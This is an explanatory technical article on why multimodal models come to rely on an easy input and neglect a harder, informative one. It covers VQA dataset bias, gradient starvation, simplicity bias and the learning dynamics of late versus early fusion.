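# Shortcut learning in multimodal models: why models ignore informative inputs that are harder to use

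## What it means for a model to ignore an input

A multimodal model is a machine learning model that takes more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text, images, video, audio or a robot's camera view. Engineers combine modalities because one often carries information that another lacks, as when a doctor has both an X-ray and a patient's written history. But a model trained on two modalities may rely mostly on one, even when making more use of the other would improve its predictions. Much of the research treats this as a form of shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that is easy to pick up and fits its training data but fails elsewhere.

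### Early visual question answering

Much of the early evidence came from visual question answering, a task in which a model receives a photograph and a question about it in ordinary language and has to produce the answer. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task and released a dataset of about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and ten million answers.

The answers were very uneven. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) reported that "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Part of the skew arose because people could see the picture when they wrote the questions, so they asked about a clock tower only when there was one. A program that answered "yes" to every question starting "Do you see a" would be right on 87% of them without using the picture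 or the rest of the question.

Models trained on this data learned these regularities. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, took 263 questions that each occurred with at least 25 images and measured how often a model's answer changed with the image. For 56% of the questions, a simple model gave the same answer for at least half the images. Two models with attention, a mechanism that weights some parts of the image more heavily than others, did so for 42% and 40%. The simple model was slightly more accurate on questions where it gave one answer for just over half the images (56%) than it was overall (54%). The paper concedes that such behavior is in some sense "correct", since the training objective is meant to capture the statistics of the dataset, which suggests that the fault lay largely in the dataset.

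Goyal and colleagues therefore changed the dataset. For each image and question, they showed a crowd worker the 24 most similar images and asked the worker to pick one to which the question still applied but with a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. Each resulting pair of similar images has the same question but different answers, so a model that uses only the question must get at least one wrong. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, for example because a banana that is not yellow is hard to find. For about 9%, the majority answer for the new image matched the old one.

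Models trained on the original data did worse on the balanced data. The winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge fell from 60.4% on the original data to 54.2% on the balanced data, and reached 59.1% after training on the full balanced set, which is about twice as large. Comparing two simpler models of similar design, one of which received only the question, shows the image's contribution more clearly. On the original data, the image added 6.2 percentage points (54.4% against 48.2%). With balanced training and test data, it added 8.6 points (51.6% against 43.0%). Balancing increased the image's contribution, but a model given only the question could still achieve most of the score.

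Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, pointed to a reason. Training and test questions still came from the same distribution, so any regularity that remained in the training set also helped at test. They removed this match by grouping questions by their opening words and answer, then putting each group entirely into training or entirely into test. For example, all the "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" formed one group. After the re-split, the most common answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in test, while the kinds of images stayed the same. Stacked Attention Networks, a widely used model at the time, scored 55.9% on the original data and 26.9% on the re-split version. On yes/no questions it scored 35%, which is below chance.

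That drop may overstate how little the model used the image. The re-split data is designed so that the answer training made most likely for a type of question is wrong at test. Even a model that reads clear images correctly loses points if it falls back on familiar answers when the image is unclear. Agrawal and colleagues suggested that when the visual evidence is weak, future models could fall back on their knowledge that the sky is usually blue.

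These datasets date from an earlier generation of models, but newer models still show the same behavior. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, on classic visual illusions. Many of the models kept the same answer when the visual evidence changed.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In their toy example, a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this training data: the network can go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller.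 The data therefore could not determine which rule the network would learn. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer matched the category.

Unlike an overfitted rule, a shortcut works on new examples from the same source as the training data. It fails only when a correlation it relies on no longer holds. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common at some hospitals than others. Answering "tennis" to every question about sport is also a shortcut, but the easy cue is in one modality and the intended evidence is in another.

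### Training and fusion

A network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If the model gives "tennis" a probability of 0.9 and tennis is right, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3. The gradient describes how the loss would change if each adjustable weight in the network moved slightly. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

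w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss and η is the step size. If strengthening the link between the word "sport" and the answer "tennis" would lower the loss, the next step strengthens it. In joint training, all parts of a multimodal model learn this way from one loss, so the part that processes images is corrected only through the errors of the whole model.

Multimodal models differ in where they combine their modalities. In late fusion, each modality has its own encoder, a sub-network that turns raw input into features, and the model combines these features only near the output. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a minimal version in which the network adds the features from two encoders, and a linear classifier then chooses a label. Early fusion combines the modalities at or near the input. VisualBERT, an example given in *Can VLMs Actually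 See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), processes text and image in a single network from the start. Many recent systems fall in between. LLaVA, for instance, encodes the image separately, then passes the result to a language model, which processes it alongside the text. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (Zhang, Latham and Saxe, 2024) shows, for a simplified class of networks, that where a network combines modalities affects how long it goes on learning from one modality alone.

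### Four different cases

A model can "ignore" an input in several senses, which require different remedies. Blanking out the image is often not enough to tell them apart.

The input may simply be redundant. Formally, the second input X₂ is redundant when it adds no information about the output Y once the first input X₁ is known:

I(Y; X₂ | X₁) = H(Y | X₁) − H(Y | X₁, X₂) = 0

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is conditional mutual information. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, created complete redundancy by giving a network the same grey-scale image of a digit twice, as if the copies were two modalities. A network that uses only one copy loses no information. Whether an input is redundant depends on the data. If every banana in the training photographs is yellow, the image is redundant for the question "What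 color is the banana?", but it is no longer redundant once the data include a green banana.

In other cases, an input is informative but the model never learns from it. Wu and colleagues also trained networks on two versions of each digit, one in grey and one in color. Color correlated strongly with the digit in the training set but only weakly in the test set. A network that saw only the grey image reached 99% accuracy, while a network trained jointly on both images reached 45%. Part of the gap is an artifact, because the joint network averages two predictions and one of them comes from the branch that receives the misleading color. But a network of the same design reached 91% when the training procedure pushed it to learn from whichever input it was learning from more slowly, so most of the gap came from training.

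Huang and colleagues found something similar when classifying products from pictures and text, a task with less artificial data. They took the image encoder from a jointly trained network, froze it, and tested how well its features alone could identify each class. For some classes, such as "fabric" and "business", accuracy dropped to zero, although a network trained only on images had recognized some of those products. This test gives fairly direct evidence of what the encoder learned, because it does not depend on how the full model weighs its inputs.

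A model can also represent the information internally but give an answer that does not reflect it. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used 197 pairs of images in which an edit changes the correct count, such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited version with three. A small vision-language model answered correctly on 138 of the normal images and 6 of the edited ones. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the count from the model's internal activity. Among the cases where the model gave the familiar number, a reliable probe favored the correct count at some intermediate layer about half the time. In the other half, the model may simply have failed to register the edit, so a wrong answer alone does not show which kind of failure occurred.

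The competing cue can also come from the image itself. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked a model which of two objects was closer to the camera. Nearer objects usually sit lower in a picture, but the test used rendered scenes in which this cue pointed to the wrong object. A probe recovered the correct order in 99.0% of the items, while the model answered 42.8% correctly. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) describes a similar gap for diagrams. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can read, but it does not prove that the model could have used it.

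Finally, an input may influence the output at test even though training never taught the model to use it for that task. Suppose a user attaches a small drawing of a heart to a programming exercise. The drawing is irrelevant to the exercise, and nobody trained the model to treat it as a hint, but associations from earlier training on general data could still change the answer. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) investigates this kind of influence, using simple visual symbols alongside tasks that need only text. The evidence for this case is thinner than for the others, but the case still matters for measurement because a tester who removes the drawing and sees the answer change could mistake that for competent use of the image.

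Confusing these cases can lead to wrong conclusions. Sim and colleagues discuss an experiment in which switching off certain neurons that respond to both images and text barely reduced performance on medical and driving tasks, and they infer that those tasks do not require visual input. That does not follow, because a model that had never learned to use the images would give the same result even if the images contained useful information.

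### Names for the problem

The literature has several names for this neglect, each with a different emphasis. "Unimodal bias" goes back to *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019), which aimed to stop question-answering models from relying on regularities in the question. Wu and colleagues call it "greedy learning" because they hypothesize that a network relies on the modality it learns from fastest and does not go on to learn from the rest. Huang and colleagues call it "modality competition". In their account, encoders compete during joint training, and random starting weights help determine which ones win. Du and colleagues (2023) use "modality laziness" in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, and give a small example in which joint training learns three features where separate training on each modality would learn six. Makino and colleagues (2023) use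 "modality underutilization".

More recently, Sim and colleagues have used "modality collapse" for cases where a model with one modality scores about as well as a model with both. This criterion also includes cases where the second modality is merely redundant. Zhang and colleagues treat the five older names as labels for one phenomenon, but define unimodal bias as learning from different modalities at different points in joint training. From here on, "unimodal bias" more broadly means over-reliance on one modality, whether the model failed to learn from the other or learned from it but used it too little. The term does not cover ignoring an input that is redundant.

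## How an easy predictor stops a harder one from being learned

Training changes a network only in directions that lower its loss. Explaining why a network ignores an informative input therefore requires working out how much that input could have lowered the loss and then finding what kept training from achieving that reduction.

### How much a second input can lower the loss

Call the easy input A, the harder input B and the correct output Y. In visual question answering, A might be the question and B the image. The logarithmic loss introduced earlier goes by the name of cross-entropy. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, split its average value into two parts. For a model that receives only A, the split is:

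average loss = H(Y | A) + D

H(Y | A) is the uncertainty about Y that remains given A, and no model can reduce it without further information. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero for a perfect model. The lowest loss a model can reach is therefore H(Y | A) with A alone and H(Y | A, B) with both inputs. Adding B lowers this minimum by I(Y; B | A), the conditional mutual information defined earlier.

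For example, suppose that the answer is "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and that A points to the right answer in 95% of cases, whichever answer is right. Before the model sees A, its uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards, it is:

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

A has removed about 0.71 bits of loss. B can remove at most the other 0.29, and only if A and B together determine every answer. A model that gives A's answer a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.07 bits when A is right and 4.3 bits when A is wrong, so the 5% of examples on which A is wrong account for about three quarters of the remaining loss.

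B can remove only the uncertainty that A leaves. If B predicted the answer perfectly, it would remove the full bit on its own but only 0.29 bits after A. An input can also be more informative alongside another than alone. An image provides very little information about the answer to an unknown question, but it may provide a great deal once the model has the question.

Ignoring B is optimal only when I(Y; B | A) is zero. Otherwise, a predictor that uses both A and B can achieve a lower loss than one that uses only A. A network may still ignore B because its weight updates did not lead to that solution (optimization), because it had too little training data to learn B's rule reliably (limited data), or because it was too small to represent that rule (limited capacity).

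When A is always right on the training distribution, B is redundant there. Several of the best-known experiments below have this form. They show which of several equally accurate rules a network learns, which matters if one of those rules later fails. Experiments in which A is sometimes wrong can show something stronger, that a network ends up with a higher loss than it could have reached.

### Gradient starvation

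One reason for missing the lower loss is that an easy feature can use up the training signal that a harder one needs. To see how, take a yes/no task and code the answers as y = +1 and y = −1. The network produces a score f, and the margin of an example is z = y · f. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a larger margin means a more confident one. For two classes, cross-entropy takes the form of the logistic loss:

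L = log(1 + e^(−z))

∂L/∂z = −σ(−z), where σ(−z) = 1 / (1 + e^z)

Now suppose that the score is a weighted sum of an easy and a hard feature, f = w_A · x_A + w_B · x_B. The gradient for the harder feature's weight is then:

∂L/∂w_B = −σ(−z) · y · x_B

The factor σ(−z) depends on the margin z, which the easy feature also affects. At the start of training, z is 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once the easy feature alone has pushed the margin to 4, the factor is about 0.018. The training signal for the harder feature has then shrunk about 28-fold, although that feature has not changed. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this loss of signal "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

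Starvation is less severe when the easy feature makes mistakes. In the 95% example, a model that makes the best use of A has a margin of about 2.9 where A is right and −2.9 where A is wrong. The factor is 0.05 for the examples A gets right and 0.95 for those it gets wrong. If B predicts perfectly, its average signal falls from 0.5 to 0.095, about a fifth of its initial strength. Half of the remaining signal comes from the 5% of examples that A gets wrong. A perfect shortcut has no such examples, so the signal for B keeps shrinking as the model grows more confident.

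Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a version of the effect for features that differ in frequency. In their setting, every training example of one class contains a first feature, and only some also contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. If the second feature occurs in a tenth of the class's training examples, and training stops once the network gives each of them a probability of at least 99.99% of belonging to the class, the network will give an example with only the second feature a probability of at most 72%. If the second feature occurs in half the training examples, this limit rises to 99%. The proof assumes that a linear rule can separate the two classes and that the classes activate different neurons from the start of training. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call these assumptions very strong.

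The same paper tested this on photographs by brightening every dog and darkening every cat. A standard network trained on these photographs classified new ones with the same alteration perfectly, but got only 43.2% of unaltered ones right. The paper concludes that the network used only brightness. That may be true, but a network that had also learned a little about whiskers and ears could fail in the same way if it gave brightness far more weight.

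Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a cleaner example with points on a plane. The two classes form interlocking crescents, and the network has 500 hidden units, which is plenty for the task. When no straight line can separate the crescents, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly to open a gap of 0.1 between the classes, and the network separated them by horizontal position alone, with a boundary very close to the points. Training for longer did not restore the curved boundary, and neither did changing the optimizer or architecture, or using several standard forms of regularization (methods that discourage overfitting).

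Their theorem makes the effect precise for a simplified network. It defines a feature as a direction in which the weights can change the network's outputs on the training examples, and the feature's strength s as the size of that effect. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers r₂, the trained network's response to feature 2:

dr₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this holds when feature 1 is stronger and the features overlap slightly across training examples. The proof covers two-class tasks with two features and assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its weights. Networks in this regime keep essentially the internal features they started with, whereas practical networks learn new ones. The theorem also shows only that the network's response to the weaker feature falls, not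 that the network ignores it.

Starvation can protect a network from overfitting if the strong feature also works on new data, but it does harm when that feature stops working. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harm with a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network can predict every move in the book by following the arrows, and after that nothing in training pushes it to learn chess, even though the book contains everything it would need. Pezeshki and colleagues propose penalizing large output scores, which keeps the network from becoming so confident about the arrows that its training signal disappears.

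### Simplicity bias

Starvation explains why the signal for a second feature fades, but not which feature a network learns first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested whether a feature's simplicity determines this, using data where they could define simplicity exactly.

Each example in their main synthetic dataset has 50 features. A single threshold on one feature separates the classes, with positive examples between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five separate bands, or slabs, so a rule needs four linear pieces to tell them apart. Any one feature is enough to classify every example correctly.

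To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's values with values drawn at random from the whole dataset, which breaks the link between that feature and the label. They then measured the network's AUC, a score that is 1.0 when the network separates the classes perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. Randomizing the simple feature lowered the score to 0.5, while randomizing all the slab features at once left it at 1.0 and barely changed the network's outputs. The result was the same for three kinds of network, and for a dataset with one simple feature and 249 slab features. Simplicity was also relative, since networks trained on one five-slab feature and many seven-slab features relied only on the five-slab one.

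They then built an image version by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class had zeros above cars, and the other had ones above trucks. Four standard image networks classified these pictures perfectly by the digit and ignored the photograph. One of the four reached 95.4% on the photographs alone, so the photographs were also informative.

A lack of data or capacity cannot explain the synthetic result. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the networks learned the slabs from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy. But the simple feature and the digit each predicted the label perfectly, so the harder features could not improve predictions on the training distribution.

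In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature ambiguous for 10% of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%, and combined it with seven-slab features that each allowed 100%. Here, learning the slabs could have lowered the loss by 0.1 bits per example. (This is less than the 0.29 bits in the earlier example because the simple feature fails only where its value is visibly ambiguous.) The networks still relied on the simple feature and got 94–95% of new examples right, even after an extensive search over training settings. On the training examples they scored between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is more than the simple feature allows. They had probably memorized many of the ambiguous examples, and once a network has memorized an example, that example produces little gradient for learning the slabs.

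The paper also proves a result for a smaller case with one simple feature, one three-slab feature and many features of pure noise. In a network with one hidden layer, the weights on the simple feature grow, while those on the slab feature hardly move from their starting values. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, attribute this to the early gradients. For the simple feature, every example pushes the weight in the same direction. For the slab feature, one class sits at 0 and the other at −1 and +1, so the pushes largely cancel. This fits well with starvation, because the slab feature starts with a weak signal, and by the time the network could use it, the network already classifies the examples with the simple feature and the signal is gone.

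Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the proof to a much broader family of datasets. They assume that the features are independent of one another within each class, and that exactly one of them separates the classes with a single, sufficiently wide gap. As in the earlier proof, this feature predicts the class perfectly. Under these assumptions, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up depending on that feature alone, no matter how many others could separate the classes with a more complicated boundary.

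### Predictive power and availability

Having a boundary with few linear pieces is only one way a feature can be easy. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use the broader term availability for how easily a network can extract and use a feature. They generated data in which they could change a feature's availability without changing its predictive power (how reliably it indicates the label).

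The researchers built each example from two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The sign of the core feature matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut matches it no more often than that. They embedded both numbers in a list of 100 inputs and made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution. In other experiments, they made one feature harder to extract by passing it through several layers of a random network. Neither change affects how well the feature predicts the label.

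Because the two features were correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier would rely partly on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated that classifier's reliance on the shortcut and subtracted it from the network's. The difference, which they call shortcut bias, is zero for a network that weighs the features correctly.

When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the available one, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias toward the available feature. Networks with only linear units had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The researchers also tested images containing a colored circle and a colored square, and changed availability by making the circle larger. A standard image network relied more on the circle even when the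 color of the square predicted the label better.

A theoretical analysis in the same paper shows how the two properties trade off. In a simplified network with rectified linear units, a common nonlinear type, the output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a · μ. Here a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, which rises with predictive power. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04, so the output becomes more sensitive to the weaker feature once its amplification exceeds about 1.24 times that of the stronger one. In a linear network, the difference in sensitivity is zero whatever the amplification.

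This formula is best used to predict the direction of the bias. It gives little information about the bias's size, and its derivation assumes a very wide two-layer network, little variation within each class and an approximation to the network's behavior. The result for linear networks is consistent with the starvation argument. When the features are imperfect, a linear network keeps receiving some signal for the harder one, so starvation can slow learning without changing what the network eventually learns.

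Hermann and colleagues also tested models on photographs of land birds and water birds with matching or mismatched backgrounds. They kept the bird's predictive power at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell far more steeply than an optimal classifier's would. Accuracy recovered when the researchers made the background smaller or removed its color. This is good evidence that availability matters in realistic images too, because these changes make the background less prominent while the bird stays informative.

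In natural data, a feature's availability and its predictiveness are harder to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how strongly a shortcut correlated with the true label and found that its availability rose with the correlation. This is expected if availability partly reflects how fast a network learns a feature, because a more predictive feature also gets a more consistent gradient.

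### The cost of describing a rule

None of these accounts says much about the amount of training data. Marty and colleagues do, by treating learning as a form of compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of a dataset when they already have the inputs. One way is to send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever corrections the rule needs. A complicated rule takes longer to describe but needs fewer corrections. The total length of the message in bits is:

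total cost = L(rule) + N × (average loss of the rule)

L(rule) is the length of the rule's description and N is the number of examples. The minimum description length principle says to choose the rule with the lowest total. The first term stays fixed while the second grows with the data, so a simple, inaccurate rule wins on a small dataset and a complicated, accurate one wins on a large dataset. The change comes at:

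N = (extra bits to describe the better rule) / (bits saved per example)

If the simple rule uses A and the better one uses both A and B, the better rule saves at most I(Y; B | A) bits per example. In the earlier case, B saves 0.29 bits, so if the rule using both inputs takes 3,000 more bits to describe, it becomes worthwhile after a little over 10,000 examples. If A were right 99% of the time, B could save only 0.08 bits, and the rule using both would become worthwhile after about 37,000 examples. If A were always right, the rule using both would never become worthwhile, however large the dataset.

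More data therefore removes a shortcut only if the reliable feature predicts better than the shortcut on the training data and the dataset is large enough for this advantage to outweigh the feature's greater complexity. Diverse training data helps because it makes the shortcut less predictive, so the model switches to the reliable feature with fewer examples.

But more data can also do harm. Suppose the training data come from several sources, or environments, and a complicated cue reveals which source an example came from. Combining this cue with everything else gives the most accurate predictions on the training distribution, but it may fail on data from a new source. A network will learn the cue only if the dataset is large enough for the gain in accuracy to outweigh the added complexity. The pneumonia detector that learned to recognize hospitals used a cue of this general kind. A network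 can learn to recognize a hospital from little data if a metal token identifies it, but it needs a lot of data if it has to learn many faint scanner marks.

Marty and colleagues tested both cases by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape was the reliable cue. In some experiments, the digit's color was a simple shortcut, and networks relied on color when trained on small datasets and on shape when trained on large ones. In others, a column of pixels at the edge of the image held one of many arbitrary patterns that depended on the environment. Networks trained on intermediate amounts of data used shape, but those trained on more data used the patterns instead. When there were more possible patterns, this change required more data, as the theory predicts. Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed points of change had a correlation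 of 0.976.

The prediction behind that number starts from measurements that are already close to the outcome. Nobody can calculate the shortest description of a neural network, so the researchers estimated it from how much excess loss a network builds up while it learns a feature from more and more examples. A "simple" feature is therefore one that this kind of network learns from little data. The test is not circular, because they measured each feature in isolation and then predicted what would happen when the features competed. But because the theory starts from these measurements, it does not explain what makes a feature available.

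The account also helps explain why the networks in Shah and colleagues' noisy experiment did not learn the slabs alongside the simple feature, even though they had enough examples to learn the slabs alone. A network that guesses a binary label loses about one bit per example, so a rule that takes N examples to learn may require up to roughly N bits. When the slabs are the only feature, they also save up to one bit per example. Alongside the simple feature, they save only 0.1 bits per example, so switching to them could require up to ten times as much data. Even with that much data, the networks might not have switched, because gradient descent may not find the rule that compresses the data best.

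### From toy data to ordinary training

In all of these accounts, a network can rely on a less predictive feature because it is easier to learn, and the easy feature then weakens the training signal for learning anything else. The accounts differ somewhat on the cause. Pezeshki and colleagues attribute much of the problem to cross-entropy, whose gradient fades as the network becomes confident. But the proof by Shah and colleagues uses hinge loss, whose gradient stays at full strength until an example reaches a set margin and then drops to zero. So changing the loss would not necessarily solve the problem.

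The two accounts also differ on whether collecting more of the same data will help. On the compression account, it will eventually lead the model to use a harder feature that improves predictions. On the starvation account, this is less likely, because the network may have lost most of the signal for that feature early in training. For a perfect shortcut, the remedy on both accounts is data in which the shortcut sometimes fails.

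Nearly all the precise results depend on data that the researchers constructed. They knew what the features were, could separate them cleanly and often made at least one of them perfectly predictive. Real inputs contain many partly predictive features that interact, which Marty and colleagues list as the main limitation of their theory. The proofs cover very wide or shallow networks. Most of the experiments also put the competing features in a single image or list of numbers, which one network processes from the first layer, but many multimodal models have a separate encoder for each modality.

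The best evidence from ordinary data comes from Şirin and colleagues, who studied images in which texture matters more than shape, such as tissue samples, textiles and types of ground. An image's low-frequency components vary smoothly, like shading, while its high-frequency components carry fine detail. Networks trained from scratch based most of their decisions on a few low-frequency components. When the researchers removed these from the training and test images and trained new networks, accuracy on the original task rose by up to 10%. Removing part of an image cannot add information about its class, so the first networks must have failed to learn something useful in the components that remained. The gain was only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the data.

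Most current vision-language models start from pretrained networks, and pretraining changes which features are easy to learn. Marty and colleagues suggest that it makes complex rules easier to learn because the network already contains part of their description. The evidence for this is mixed. Şirin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of several pretrained image models. With DINOv2, removing the images' low-frequency components still raised accuracy on ground types by up to 1.5%, while with the much larger DINOv3 it made little difference at first. With CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, accuracy fell sharply. Şirin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that CLIP is heavily biased toward low frequencies, though it could also mean that CLIP's frozen features did not suit the altered images.

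Hermann and colleagues found that changes to the background also affected image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Morwani and colleagues point out that a pretrained model may contain rich features that later training on a small dataset does not use. Pretraining can therefore make a harder feature easier to learn without ensuring that the final model relies on it. It can also make the easy feature even easier to learn, for instance when a language model has already learned which answers usually follow which questions.

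## How two input streams compete during joint training

When each modality has its own encoder, a network can finish learning from one modality before it makes real progress on the other. How long the network learns from only one modality depends on the data and on where the network combines the two. Zhang and colleagues derived these results for linear networks, which can only compute weighted sums of their inputs. Such networks are much simpler than practical ones, but with two or more layers they still learn in distinct stages.

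### Why late fusion produces a unimodal phase

Take two inputs, x_A and x_B, each a single number with an average of zero, and a target y. The smallest two-layer network with late fusion multiplies each input by two weights and adds the results:

ŷ = a₂a₁x_A + b₂b₁x_B

Here ŷ is the network's prediction, and training reduces the average squared difference between y and ŷ. The network's total weight on A is a₂a₁, and its total weight on B is b₂b₁. One training step changes the first-layer weights by:

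Δa₁ = η · a₂ · e_A

Δb₁ = η · b₂ · e_B

As before, η is the step size, and e_A is the covariance between x_A and the network's current error, y − ŷ. This covariance is zero when changing the weight on A can no longer reduce the loss. The second-layer weights follow the same rule with the layers swapped.

Each layer's update is therefore proportional to the weight in the other layer. If b₁ and b₂ are both zero, neither changes, however well x_B would predict the remaining error. Networks usually start with small random weights, so both branches grow slowly at first. Suppose branch A grows faster. Once it fits the target as well as A allows, e_A is zero and the branch stops changing. If branch B is still tiny at that point, the network almost stops learning. This is the unimodal phase, in which the network has learned from one modality but not yet from the other.

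During this phase, the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some directions. Late fusion creates one set of saddle points where the network uses only A and another where it uses only B. Because b₁ and b₂ are very small but not zero, they keep growing, and the network eventually leaves the saddle and learns from B. Until then, the loss is nearly flat, so an engineer could wrongly conclude that training has finished.

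With early fusion, the two inputs share the second-layer weight:

ŷ = w₂(a₁x_A + b₁x_B)

Δb₁ = η · w₂ · e_B

Learning from A makes w₂ large, so b₁ then changes whenever x_B predicts some of the remaining error, even if b₁ starts at zero. The network therefore cannot settle on a solution that uses only A while B could still lower the loss. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, early-fusion networks learned from both inputs almost simultaneously, while late-fusion networks trained on the same data went through a clear plateau.

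### How long the phase lasts

At the start of training, the network's output is close to zero, so its error is close to the target y. The weights in each branch then grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to the covariance between that branch's input and y. Suppose this covariance is 4 for branch A and 1 for branch B, the inputs are uncorrelated, and every weight starts at 0.0001. By the time the weights in A have grown 10,000-fold, to 1, those in B have grown only tenfold, to 0.001. The weights in B still have to grow a thousandfold at their slower rate, so the network takes four times as long to learn from B as from A.

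If the inputs correlate with each other, learning from A also changes the rate for B. For small starting weights, Zhang and colleagues derive the ratio of the two learning times:

t_B / t_A = 1 + (|c_A| − |c_B|) / |c_B − (c_A / v_A) · c_AB|

A is the input with the larger covariance with the target. The times t_A and t_B are when the total weight on each input reaches half of the level at which it first settles. The variance of x_A is v_A, and c_AB is the covariance between the two inputs. The numerator reflects A's faster start. The denominator is the covariance between x_B and the error that remains once the network has fitted A. (If each modality is a list of numbers, vectors and matrices of covariances take the place of these single values.)

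For example, let y = x_A + x_B, with standard deviations of 2 for x_A and 1 for x_B, and a correlation of ρ between them. Then c_A = 4 + 2ρ and c_B = 1 + 2ρ, so the numerator is 3. The denominator simplifies to 1 − ρ², which gives:

t_B / t_A = 1 + 3 / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation ρ | Weight on A during the unimodal phase | Variance of y left unexplained by A | t_B / t_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 out of 5.0 | 4 |
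| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 out of 7.0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.45 | 0.19 out of 8.6 | 16.8 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0 out of 9.0 | infinite |

The correct weight on A is 1, but during the unimodal phase the network also uses A to predict whatever part of B correlates with it, which Zhang and colleagues call mis-attribution. The network corrects this when it learns from B. Until then, the correlation reduces both how much B could improve the predictions and how strongly training pushes the network to use B.

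The ratio can overstate this effect because correlation also raises c_A, so the network learns from A sooner. In this example, the network learns from B at the same point in training whether ρ is 0 or 0.5, and the ratio rises from 4 to 5 only because t_A falls. When ρ is 0.9, the network does take longer to learn from B, by a factor of about 2.9.

The same ratio holds for logistic loss, because the two losses have proportional gradients while the network's outputs are small. A unimodal phase can therefore occur without the mechanism that drives gradient starvation, in which the gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes confident.

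### When "later" becomes "never"

At a correlation of 1, x_A is always twice x_B, so y is always 1.5 times x_A. Once the weight on A reaches 1.5, the network makes no errors on the training distribution, so using B can't reduce the error further. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of this case, the weight on B stayed close to zero.

This does no harm as long as B remains redundant. But if x_A is 2 and x_B is −1, the correct output is 1 and the network predicts 3. Early fusion would only partly solve this problem, because no training example could separate the two inputs' contributions. Every update would change the two first-layer weights in a ratio of 2 to 1, so the network would end up with weights of about 1.2 and 0.6 and predict 1.8.

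If the inputs are not fully redundant, a linear network eventually learns from both. Hermann and colleagues likewise found that linear networks show little lasting bias toward the more available feature. Zhang and colleagues showed that the bias can still become permanent when data are scarce, using two inputs of 50 numbers each and a noisy target. With 700 training examples, both early and late fusion reached a lower error on new data than any network using only one input could.

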